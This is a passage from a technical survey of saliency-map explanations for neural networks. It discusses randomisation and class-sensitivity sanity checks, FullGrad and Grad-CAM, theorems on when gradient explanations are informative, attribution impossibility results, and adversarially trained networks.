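With Input×Gradient and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute values kept much of their ranking. With the signs included, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so black pixels score zero when the baseline is black, and two random gradients produce maps with the same silhouette. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes maps similar regardless of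 the weights, and that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

Even the plain gradient of a random network can outline objects. In a network with one convolutional filter, trained or random, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and which nearby neurons are active. The neurons are all active or all inactive across a uniform patch of the image, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

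### Explaining a different class

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) applied both checks to FullGrad and other methods, using VGG-16. For the class check, it used photographs from PASCAL VOC07, a dataset with outlines of the objects in each picture.

Khakzar and colleagues first tested the maps with the pointing game, using photographs that contain objects of several classes. They made one map for each class present, and a map scored a hit if its highest value fell inside the outline of that class's object. A method that ignores the class can still do fairly well by always highlighting the most prominent object. They therefore added a restricted game, in which they made a map only for the highest-scoring class and compared it with the outlines of all the objects.

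In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a perfect method hits both objects in the original game and scores 100%. In the restricted game, its dog map hits the dog but misses the cat, so it scores 50%. A method that points at the dog whatever the class scores 50% in both games. Because the two methods get the same restricted score, the useful measure is how much each method's score drops from the original game to the restricted one.

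Their second test measured the rank correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, averaged over all the VOC07 images. They compared the maps using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. A class-sensitive method should have a low correlation.

| Method | Pointing accuracy, original | Pointing accuracy, restricted | Correlation between classes |
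|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1% | 48.9% | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM with signs dropped | 60.4% | 58.1% | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2% | 54.1% | 0.37 |
| FullGrad | 58.4% | 50.5% | 0.48 |
| Input-gradient | 52.7% | 45.1% | 0.44 |
| Guided backpropagation | 48.7% | 47.5% | 0.99 |

Grad-CAM normally keeps the signs of its channels when it adds them up. When Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before adding, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69 and the drop between the two pointing games shrank from 25.2 points to 2.3. They conclude that FullGrad, which also takes absolute values, recovers the prominent objects in a photograph regardless of the prediction.

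They also randomised VGG-16 layer by layer on 1,000 ImageNet images and report that the FullGrad maps changed little. Anyone repeating this check should randomise the biases too. Many initialisation routines reset them to zero, in which case the bias-gradients also become zero and the map changes for a trivial reason.

### What the signs do, and what they don't

A map without signs shows evidence for a class and evidence against it in the same way, which is also why the default FullGrad map can't distinguish f from −f. But dropping the signs is only part of the problem for two classes whose scores aren't exact opposites.

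In this example, a layer has two filters, and the input is a photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. The first filter responds only to the dog, the second only to the cat, and both have a bias of 1. The derivatives of the "dog" score with respect to the two active neurons are 3 and −1, and those of the "cat" score are −1 and 3. Each pair below gives the map's values on the left and right of the photograph.

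| How the bias-gradients are combined | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Positive parts only | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Absolute values | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Absolute values, each channel rescaled | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

If the software only takes absolute values, the maximum is still on the right animal. The two maps become identical only when the software also rescales each channel from 0 to 1, as FullGrad's default processing does, because rescaling removes the difference between 3 and 1.

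Keeping only the positive parts separates the classes perfectly here. This matters because Khakzar and colleagues, in their abstract, blame "exclusively aggregating positive gradients" and name FullGrad as an example. FullGrad takes absolute values, as they correctly describe in the body of the paper. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that does discard negative gradients, had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for Grad-CAM with absolute values. Grad-CAM++ also weights the gradients differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding negative gradients, but it gives no reason to treat that operation as equivalent to taking absolute values.

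Guided backpropagation fails for another reason. It discards negative signals at every layer on the way back to the input, whereas FullGrad uses ordinary derivatives and drops the signs only at the end. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds that many methods with a modified backward pass fail because maps that start from different classes become alike as they move back through the layers. Repeated multiplication by positive numbers has this effect. For example, if one class starts with (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), and each layer replaces (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b), the results after three layers are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are almost the same. Methods that rely on the plain gradient don't have this problem.

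The rise from 0.03 to 0.69 is also partly due to Grad-CAM multiplying its weights by the activations, which are the same whichever class is being explained. In the four earlier blocks of VGG-16, Grad-CAM with signs dropped had correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. When Khakzar and colleagues summed gradients without multiplying by activations, still dropping the signs, the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.43 across all five blocks. FullGrad multiplies by biases rather than activations, so its absolute values probably have a smaller effect than the Grad-CAM experiment suggests.

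The input-gradient is a better reference point for FullGrad. It scored 0.44 to FullGrad's 0.48, and it lost 7.6 points in the restricted pointing game, where FullGrad lost 7.9. By these measures, FullGrad is much less class-sensitive than Grad-CAM but hardly less so than the input-gradient. Khakzar and colleagues noticed that the gradient seemed class-insensitive on many images and left the reason to future work.

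Part of the reason may be how they drew and compared the maps. *There and Back Again* (2020), which introduced the correlation test, found negative correlations when it added the gradient's values with their signs, because features that raise the top class's score tend to lower the bottom one's. HOG in its usual form can't detect such a reversal, since a map and its negative have the same edges. A signed FullGrad map would have shown how much of the 0.48 comes from dropping the signs, but the paper doesn't include one.

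### Comparing the two most likely classes

Grad-CAM's 0.03 comes from an easy comparison, because the lowest-scoring class is usually absent from the photograph and Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes evidence against that class. Users more often want to know why the network chose one plausible class over another.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes on ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the two sets typically overlapped by less than half. This standard is lenient because two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of those pixels. Grad-CAM still failed on three of four networks. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19 the one-sided p-value rounded to 1, which indicates the overlap was typically above half. On the fourth network, DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM passed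 when computed at the last convolutional layer and failed at the normalisation layer that follows it.

A large overlap isn't always an error. If a network's top two classes for an image are tiger shark and great white shark, the same fin can be good evidence for both. A map of the difference between the two scores would show what separates them. Williamson and colleagues do something similar by removing from the gradient whatever it shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. The resulting maps had a typical overlap below half on all four networks. But the pixels that distinguish two classes aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to either score. On VGG-19, deleting the top pixels in these maps lowered the network's confidence by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM.

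### The dispute over randomisation

Critics of the randomisation check mostly agree that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but they dispute what a high or low similarity shows.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two explanations for a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better than all three when they blurred the highest-ranked parts of the image and measured the fall in the output.

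The first is that noise does well. Many studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the method appears to respond strongly to the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage. Removal tests tend to reward blurring, so the two kinds of test can favour opposite changes to the same map.

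The second explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map will leave the patch blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, the signal can also bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so a similar map was the correct result.

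Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, with activations in one group ten times as strong as in the other, and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total is at least as large is about 3%. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of the layers above it.

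Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether randomisation changes a map, not to rank the methods that pass. Their second explanation is weaker once every layer is random, because no trained features remain. If a map still doesn't change, it can't reflect what the network learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the test images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight the digit, and both may be right. They built tasks where the correct maps should differ. In one, each image paired an object from a relevant group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from an irrelevant group, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the relevant object. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random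 network.

The example maps show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. They don't show that it depends on the class, because the network had learned to ignore the second object. The correlation of 0.99 between classes in Khakzar and colleagues' test is compatible with this result. Both findings fit the interpretation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) that maps of this kind represent the input information the network uses, rather than scores for how much each input matters. If so, guided backpropagation could help to find a network that relies on the background, but not to explain why a network chose "dog" over "cat".

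Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to repair the maps by making the classes compete for pixels. They compute Input×Gradient for every class, then keep a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class scores higher there, and its negative score only if no other class scores lower. With 1,000 classes and random gradients, only a few pixels in a thousand survive, so randomising a layer leaves the map almost blank. The competition does remove outlines that every class shares, but the map passes the randomisation check almost automatically because the rule itself blanks it.

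Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. On VGG-16 the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for a small part of the differences. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity rises:

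(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy comes from a histogram of the scores and is higher when they are spread over many values. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. But a histogram doesn't record where each score is. If randomisation changes a map from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the histogram stays the same and the result is zero, although the map now highlights a different pixel. In some settings, a purely random map also ranked above real methods such as Grad-CAM.

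Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That version rules out very little, since even a map of random noise generated from the network's weights would pass without explaining anything. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

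The choice of similarity measure alone can determine the test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared one method's maps before and after full randomisation on 28 images. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and their top tenths overlapped by 11%, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high whenever two maps share a large, even background. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99 but opposite rankings.

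Recent studies address some of these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and reports similarity after full randomisation, though it still drops the signs before comparing ranks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, uses five random versions of the model and compares each map with the input, which shows how much of the similarity the input alone could account for. The check can still expose a clear failure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps that one method, SplitLRP, produced before and after randomisation were nearly identical, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00.

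### An example from crop disease

*FedXCrop* (2026) used the check on a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. It randomised the network's weights from the final layer (the classifier) downwards and computed the rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones. Its SmoothGrad maps used absolute gradients.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
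| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random classifier, the network could no longer tell one disease from another, but the SmoothGrad maps stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that much of its map reflects low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned.

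In the lower rows of the table, the correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was random, not far above Grad-CAM's 0.18. If the maps reflected only edges and texture, they should have stayed similar. SmoothGrad therefore seems to depend on the features the network learned to detect, and much less on how the classifier turns them into a diagnosis. This pattern follows from Binder and colleagues' argument, and dropping the signs probably strengthens it. The sample was also small (40 images, all of apple leaves), so the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 may mean nothing.

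The result affects how to interpret the study's finding that, for the same network, SmoothGrad's highest value fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. This may not show that the network bases its diagnosis on the lesions, because lesions contrast strongly with healthy leaf, and the researchers point out that a method driven by the image alone would also tend to find them.

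## Deciding what may be concluded from a map

Even when a map is correct and has passed the tests in the last two sections, it still has to be interpreted. People usually read it as evidence about inputs they haven't tried. For example, if a dog's ear is bright on the map, they expect the score for "dog" to fall when something covers the ear. Several theorems limit such inferences, and whether an inference is justified depends largely on how quickly the network's gradient can change from one input to the next.

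### What an explanation has to rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. The recipient starts out knowing that the function belongs to a class F, such as all linear functions. The prediction at an input x0 narrows F to F_predict, the functions in F with that output at x0. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the functions in F_predict that also have that explanation.

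To decide whether the second step matters, draw a random sample S of n inputs and consider every list of outputs that the remaining functions could give on it. The explanation is informative if

Pr(F_explain allows fewer lists on S than F_predict) > 0

It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every list that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

This test is easy to pass. An explanation passes even if it restricts the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of x0, because a random sample has some chance of landing there. An explanation that just repeats the prediction fails, although it is perfectly faithful to the function.

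Ruling out some functions is not enough either. A decision tree of depth three is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient at x0 is zero rules out trees with a cut exactly through x0. But for each of those trees, moving the cut slightly gives a tree that is not ruled out and has the same outputs on the sample.

For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. An output of 4.9 at (2, 0.9) and a gradient of (3, 1) leave only one linear function, 3·x1 + x2 − 2. The result changes if the recipient knows only that the function stays within some small distance ε of a linear one. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then uninformative, however small ε is:

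1. Take any function g in the class that has the right output at x0, and any finite sample of other inputs.
2. Draw a ball around x0 small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs.
3. Near the centre of the ball, replace g with a function that has the reported gradient. Join the two smoothly inside the ball.
4. The new function matches the explanation and gives the same outputs as g on the whole sample. If the ball is small enough, it also stays within ε of a linear function.

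A ReLU network can contain such a wiggle too. Add these four neurons to the small network from the earlier sections:

6·relu(x1 − 1.998) − 12·relu(x1 − 1.999) + 12·relu(x1 − 2.001) − 6·relu(x1 − 2.002)

Their sum is zero unless x1 lies between 1.998 and 2.002, and it never exceeds 0.006 in size. At x1 = 2 it is exactly zero, but its slope is −6. The output at (2, 0.9) is still 4.9, but the gradient there changes from (3, 1) to (−3, 1). Raising x1 to 2.5 raises the output to 6.4 in both networks, although someone reading the new map would expect a higher x1 to lower it.

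The completeness check doesn't detect this. The bias-gradients of the new network add up to 10, and −3·2 + 1·0.9 + 10 = 4.9. The full-gradients correctly describe the formula that applies at (2, 0.9), but they don't show how far from that point it still applies.

### How fast the gradient can change

Günther and colleagues' main theorem on gradients separates classes of functions by how fast the gradient can change. The gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials. It remains uninformative even if the size of the gradient is limited, because a tiny, rapid ripple, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret imagined in the training loss, can still change the slope at x0 while barely affecting the output.

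The gradient becomes informative when there is also a limit β on how fast it can change, so that the gradients at two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between them. Polynomials with limited degree and coefficients satisfy this condition. The limit gives the recipient a usable guarantee:

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2)·‖y − x‖²

At a distance t from x, the gradient has changed by at most β·t. Adding up these changes along the way gives the right-hand side. Suppose the derivative for one feature is 3 and β is 10. Raising that feature by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.3, give or take 0.05. The output is certain to rise for any step shorter than 0.6, but for longer steps the map can't show whether it rises or falls.

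A map therefore needs to come with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. In an appendix, Günther and colleagues show that these make a gradient informative, even in the class of functions that limits only the gradient's size.

For a ReLU network, the natural radius is the distance to the edge of the linear region. Dividing the size of each neuron's value before the ReLU by the length of that value's gradient with respect to the input gives a distance for each neuron, and the smallest of these is the radius. At (2, 0.9), the three neurons of the small network give 2, 0.9 and 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07. Within 0.07 of that point, the output is exactly 4.9 plus three times the change in x1 plus the change in x2. In the network with the wiggle, the radius is only 0.001, so a user who calculated it would know that the gradient is only guaranteed to hold very close to the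 input. In a large network, the guaranteed radius is usually too small to cover any visible change to a photograph. The gradient may change little across many region boundaries, but the radius doesn't measure that.

Another appendix result covers piecewise-linear functions on a known grid. For these functions, the gradient is informative because the recipient knows where each formula applies. This doesn't extend to someone who sees only a saliency map of a ReLU network, since the network's regions depend on its weights. An engineer who has the weights can compute the region, and so can learn more from the same map than an outside auditor without them.

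People often remember only the brightest spot on a map. Günther and colleagues write that their results carry over when the recipient knows only the largest component of the gradient, but they prove this only for linear functions, where that component is informative. The negative results do carry over, since part of a gradient can't rule out more than the whole gradient. For the same reason, they apply to maps that can be computed from the gradient and the input alone, such as Input×Gradient or a gradient map without signs. Integrated gradients uses the gradient along a whole line, but with two or more features, a random sample almost surely misses that line. The replacement argument then works in a thin tube around it, so integrated gradients is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions.

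Collecting more maps doesn't help in these classes. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients remains uninformative, because a function can be changed in a tiny ball around each input to match the gradient there. Their criterion requires certainty, and they leave open whether many maps could make some functions merely improbable, which is closer to how people use evidence.

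The theorems concern tabular data, such as loan applications, and the paper leaves images to future work. They assume that every part of the input space has some chance of appearing in the sample, but photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. The negative argument still seems to hold for images, because it requires only a small ball with no sampled inputs in it. The positive results are less secure, because if no real photograph varies in some direction, the derivative in that direction gives no information about the outputs on real photographs.

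### Scores that add up can still leave the user guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies contribution maps, which have additive completeness. Its theorem also requires linearity, here meaning that when a function is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these two conditions. SHAP applies the Shapley value and usually uses a dataset average as its baseline.

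"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats reading a map as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the network has near an input x, for example whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases within a distance δ. The user decides from the map's scores alone, and the decision may be partly random. In this example, the null hypothesis is that the output rises. Specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the output falls. Each is the lowest such probability over all networks with the behaviour in question.

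A user who ignores the map and rejects with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem requires a class of functions that can extend either behaviour outside the neighbourhood with straight lines, as ReLU networks can. It also requires the baseline to have some weight outside the neighbourhood.

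Two one-input networks are enough to show how this works:

f_up(x) = (1/3)·relu(x) + (2/3)·relu(x − 1.5)

f_down(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1.5)

Both networks output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so by completeness the input gets a score of 1 in both. But between 1.5 and 2.5, f_up rises with a slope of 1 and f_down falls with a slope of −1. Whatever rule the user applies to a score of 1, the user rejects "rises" with the same probability h for both networks, so the specificity is at most 1 − h and the sensitivity at most h.

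The score can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If we redraw f_up to the left of 1.5 so that it outputs −9 at the baseline, the score at x = 2 becomes 10, although the function near x = 2 is unchanged. With several features, linearity lets us do this for each one separately.

A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that a clinical trial's eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

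The score of 1 is still correct as a contribution, but reading it as a sensitivity is a mistake, and the theorem shows how serious that mistake can be.

The failure isn't confined to carefully chosen pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions a·x² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They use a baseline distribution in which the average of x² lies between 1/2 and 1. The score and the slope then have opposite signs for more than 28% of draws. (The proof also needs the baseline's average to be zero, which the statement of the result leaves out.)

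### Why the plain gradient does better for small changes

The gradient distinguishes f_up from f_down because, at x = 2, it is 1 for f_up and −1 for f_down. It describes the function at the input, whereas a complete method also has to account for how the function behaves between the input and a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient can be used to determine with perfect accuracy whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

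This seems to conflict with the finding that gradients are uninformative for rich classes because of the phrase "sufficiently small". In the proof, the distance δ depends on the function, but the result as stated needs one δ that works for every function in the class. No such δ exists for the class of all functions with a gradient at x. A constant function and one that is flat at x but rises steeply just beyond it have the same gradient at x, so no rule based on that gradient can separate them. The result does hold if the class limits how fast the gradient can change, and it is then consistent with the finding about rich classes.

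When there is such a limit on how fast the slope can change, the gradient has an advantage over complete methods. The functions x²/4 and 2x − 0.75·x² both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so every complete method gives them the same score. Their slopes at x = 2 are 1 and −1, and neither slope ever changes faster than 1.5 per unit of x. Someone who knows this limit and the gradient can predict whether the output will rise or fall for any step from x = 2 shorter than 4/3, which they couldn't do from the limit and the score.

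The score is still informative here in Günther and colleagues' sense, because a user who also has the prediction can work out the output at the baseline and use the limit to learn something about the output at nearby inputs. An explanation can therefore be informative without answering the user's question. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

### The experiments on eight datasets

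Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks show the same problem. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

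This correctly answered two questions. The first was whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, which matters to someone trying to change a decision. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone checking whether the network relies on a watermark. They compared these answers with the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients, the input-gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input.

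SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally worked better when the baseline was the lowest value of each feature than when it was zero. On some of the tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, so that their gradients describe a larger neighbourhood around each input.

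The image result gives strong reason to doubt readings of individual pixels, but it doesn't settle whether larger bright regions are meaningful. The experiment covered ten randomly chosen pixels per image, one at a time. A single pixel usually has very little effect on a classifier, and people seldom draw conclusions from one. A test that changed whole regions would better match how people use maps.

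### A good fit in one neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods as different ways of fitting a linear formula to a network around x0. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the fit. The input-gradient uses vanishingly small random changes to the input, and SmoothGrad uses random changes of a fixed size. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses copies of the input scaled by factors between 0 and 1, and Input×Gradient uses copies scaled by factors very close to 1. Two methods can therefore give different maps for the same prediction without either containing a mistake.

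Their "no free lunch" theorem limits how far any such fit extends. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of x0, there is another in which its error reaches at least d. The line from x0 to the input where the explanation fits worst is such a neighbourhood, because the error at that input is at least d by definition.

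In the small network, the formula 3·x1 + x2 − 2 is exact near (2, 0.9). If both inputs can range from 0 to 4, the fit is worst at (0, 4), where the formula gives 2 and the network outputs 12. No linear formula can keep its error below 1.875 over this whole square, so d is 1.875 if we measure absolute error. For a network that is linear everywhere, d is zero and one formula can fit every neighbourhood.

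The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the second neighbourhood can reach very far from x0. It guarantees only that there is a failure somewhere, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete methods can fail in the neighbourhood the user asks about. The theorem still shows why the user has to name a neighbourhood before asking which map is best.

In an experiment by Han and colleagues, which explanation methods did best depended on how the test altered the inputs. They used each method to explain a small neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features it rated least important and measured the change in output. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, Input×Gradient, SHAP and LIME did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

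This framework does not include FullGrad or Grad-CAM. Han and colleagues call both methods independent of the model, citing the result that adding the same function to every class score changes the maps but not the predictions. That label is too strong, because the same addition also changes the plain gradient, which they include. Their argument about unsigned gradients is a better reason to exclude the default FullGrad map. A map without signs can't reproduce a negative weight, so it can't be a linear approximation of the network.

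### Rankings under correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result about a different kind of explanation, a ranking of features by their overall importance across a dataset. When two features are strongly correlated, training may produce one model that relies more on the first and another, equally good model that relies more on the second. A single ranking for both models can't agree with each of them and also decide which feature comes first. In this paper "complete" means that the ranking decides every pair, not that scores add up to an output. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and propose averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and accepting ties. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the order of two pixels in a map may well change when someone retrains the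 network. But the theorem doesn't make a map of one particular network wrong. (The paper's summary of earlier work says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since integrated gradients and SHAP have both.)

### Trained networks are not the worst case

These theorems show that a map alone can't exclude a wiggle 0.004 wide, even though nobody trains a network to have one. They don't show that such wiggles are common in real networks. In the climate study described earlier, realistic changes to the ocean temperatures changed CTEFNet's forecasts by about as much as its gradients predicted. The gradient results on tabular data also show that local explanations can work on trained networks.

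Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a guarantee about the average error, rather than the worst-case error, of systems that learn their local explanations from a sample of m inputs. The average error on new inputs is at most the average error on the sample plus a term for the complexity of the explanations. That term includes a factor that is 1 when all the explanations' neighbourhoods coincide and √m when none of them overlap. If none overlap, the complexity term doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the guarantee becomes useless. Wider neighbourhoods reduce this factor, but a simple formula usually fits a wide neighbourhood less well. The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary gradient map, which isn't learned from a sample, but it supports measuring how well the explanations predict outputs on realistic inputs and reporting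 the average error.

How much a worst-case result matters depends on what is at stake. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm and the developer can check it. They are concerned about uses such as loan decisions, where the recipient has to rely on the explanation and may have no access to the model.

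### Training the network to be smoother

Another approach is to change the network so that its gradients vary less. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to cause as much error as possible. Researchers have long noticed that the gradients of networks trained this way look cleaner and follow the outlines of objects.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse in two-layer networks. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the output of a linear function can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For a gradient of (3, 1) and ε = 0.05, that is 0.05·(3 + 1) = 0.2. Training against the attack therefore acts like a penalty on this sum, and such penalties tend to push many small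 derivatives to zero. The paper's example is a ResNet-50, whose map is noisy after ordinary training and sparse after adversarial training.

A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily a better guide to other inputs. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why robust networks' gradients look meaningful. In their account, a robust network responds less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image, so its gradients point mostly towards realistic images. They found this pattern in networks trained with adversarial examples, added noise or a penalty on large gradients. They also describe a regime of excessive robustness, so more robustness doesn't always improve the gradients or accuracy.

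The evidence closest to the condition in the theorems comes from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which measures how much a map changes when the input changes. On three image datasets, adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under random noise, though they were sometimes still brittle. Also smoothing the network's internal feature maps made the saliency maps both sparse and coherent. Participants in a small human evaluation found these explanations more sufficient and trustworthy, which is evidence of how the maps look to users but not of what they guarantee.

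This evidence doesn't prove that robust networks belong to the class where gradients are informative. Adversarial training limits how much the output changes, but the main theorem of Günther and colleagues shows that limiting the gradient's size isn't enough to make it informative. The deciding factor is how fast the gradient changes, and a ReLU network's gradient still jumps where its linear pieces meet. Stability under random noise is encouraging, but an average over noisy copies can miss a narrow fluctuation. Günther and colleagues say their theorem fits the observations on robust networks and leave the connection to later research.

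Retraining also replaces the network. A clear map of a robust classifier doesn't explain the ordinary classifier that a hospital already uses. If the hospital wants smoother gradients, it has to use the robust classifier for its predictions too.

### Asking the network directly

Someone with access to the network can often answer a question without a map by changing the input and running the network again. In the small network, for example, a few runs are enough to find which feature to raise from (2, 0.9) to increase the output most.

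| Amount added | Rise in output if added to x1 | Rise in output if added to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 |

The gradient of (3, 1) correctly ranks x1 above x2 at every step size, but its 3-to-1 ratio matches their actual effects only in the first row. For the larger steps, the two features have almost the same effect, because raising x2 moves the input across the crease into a region where the output is more sensitive to x2.

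Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs a user needs to find out whether a feature has any effect. Suppose that raising the feature by up to δ changes the output by at least ε at some point in that range, and that the output can't change by more than L per unit. The output then has to differ from its original value along a whole stretch around that point. If the point isn't too close to either end of the range, the stretch has a length of at least 2ε/L. The probability that n random values all miss it is at most

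(1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run misses the effect with probability at most 0.6, so at least one of five runs will find it more than 90% of the time. If the feature has no effect, no run will show one.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels, so nobody can test every combination of pixels in a photograph. But most practical questions are narrower. To find out whether a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark, a developer can compare its outputs with and without the watermark on a few hundred scans. The developer still has to choose what to put in the watermark's place, which raises the same difficulties as a removal test.

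A map and direct queries work well together. The developer can use the map to choose which of thousands of regions to try, then use queries to test whether changing those regions has the expected effect. A misleading map then wastes time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion about the regions tested. It can still cause the developer to overlook a region that matters, so it is worth querying some dark regions too.

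### A caption for the running example

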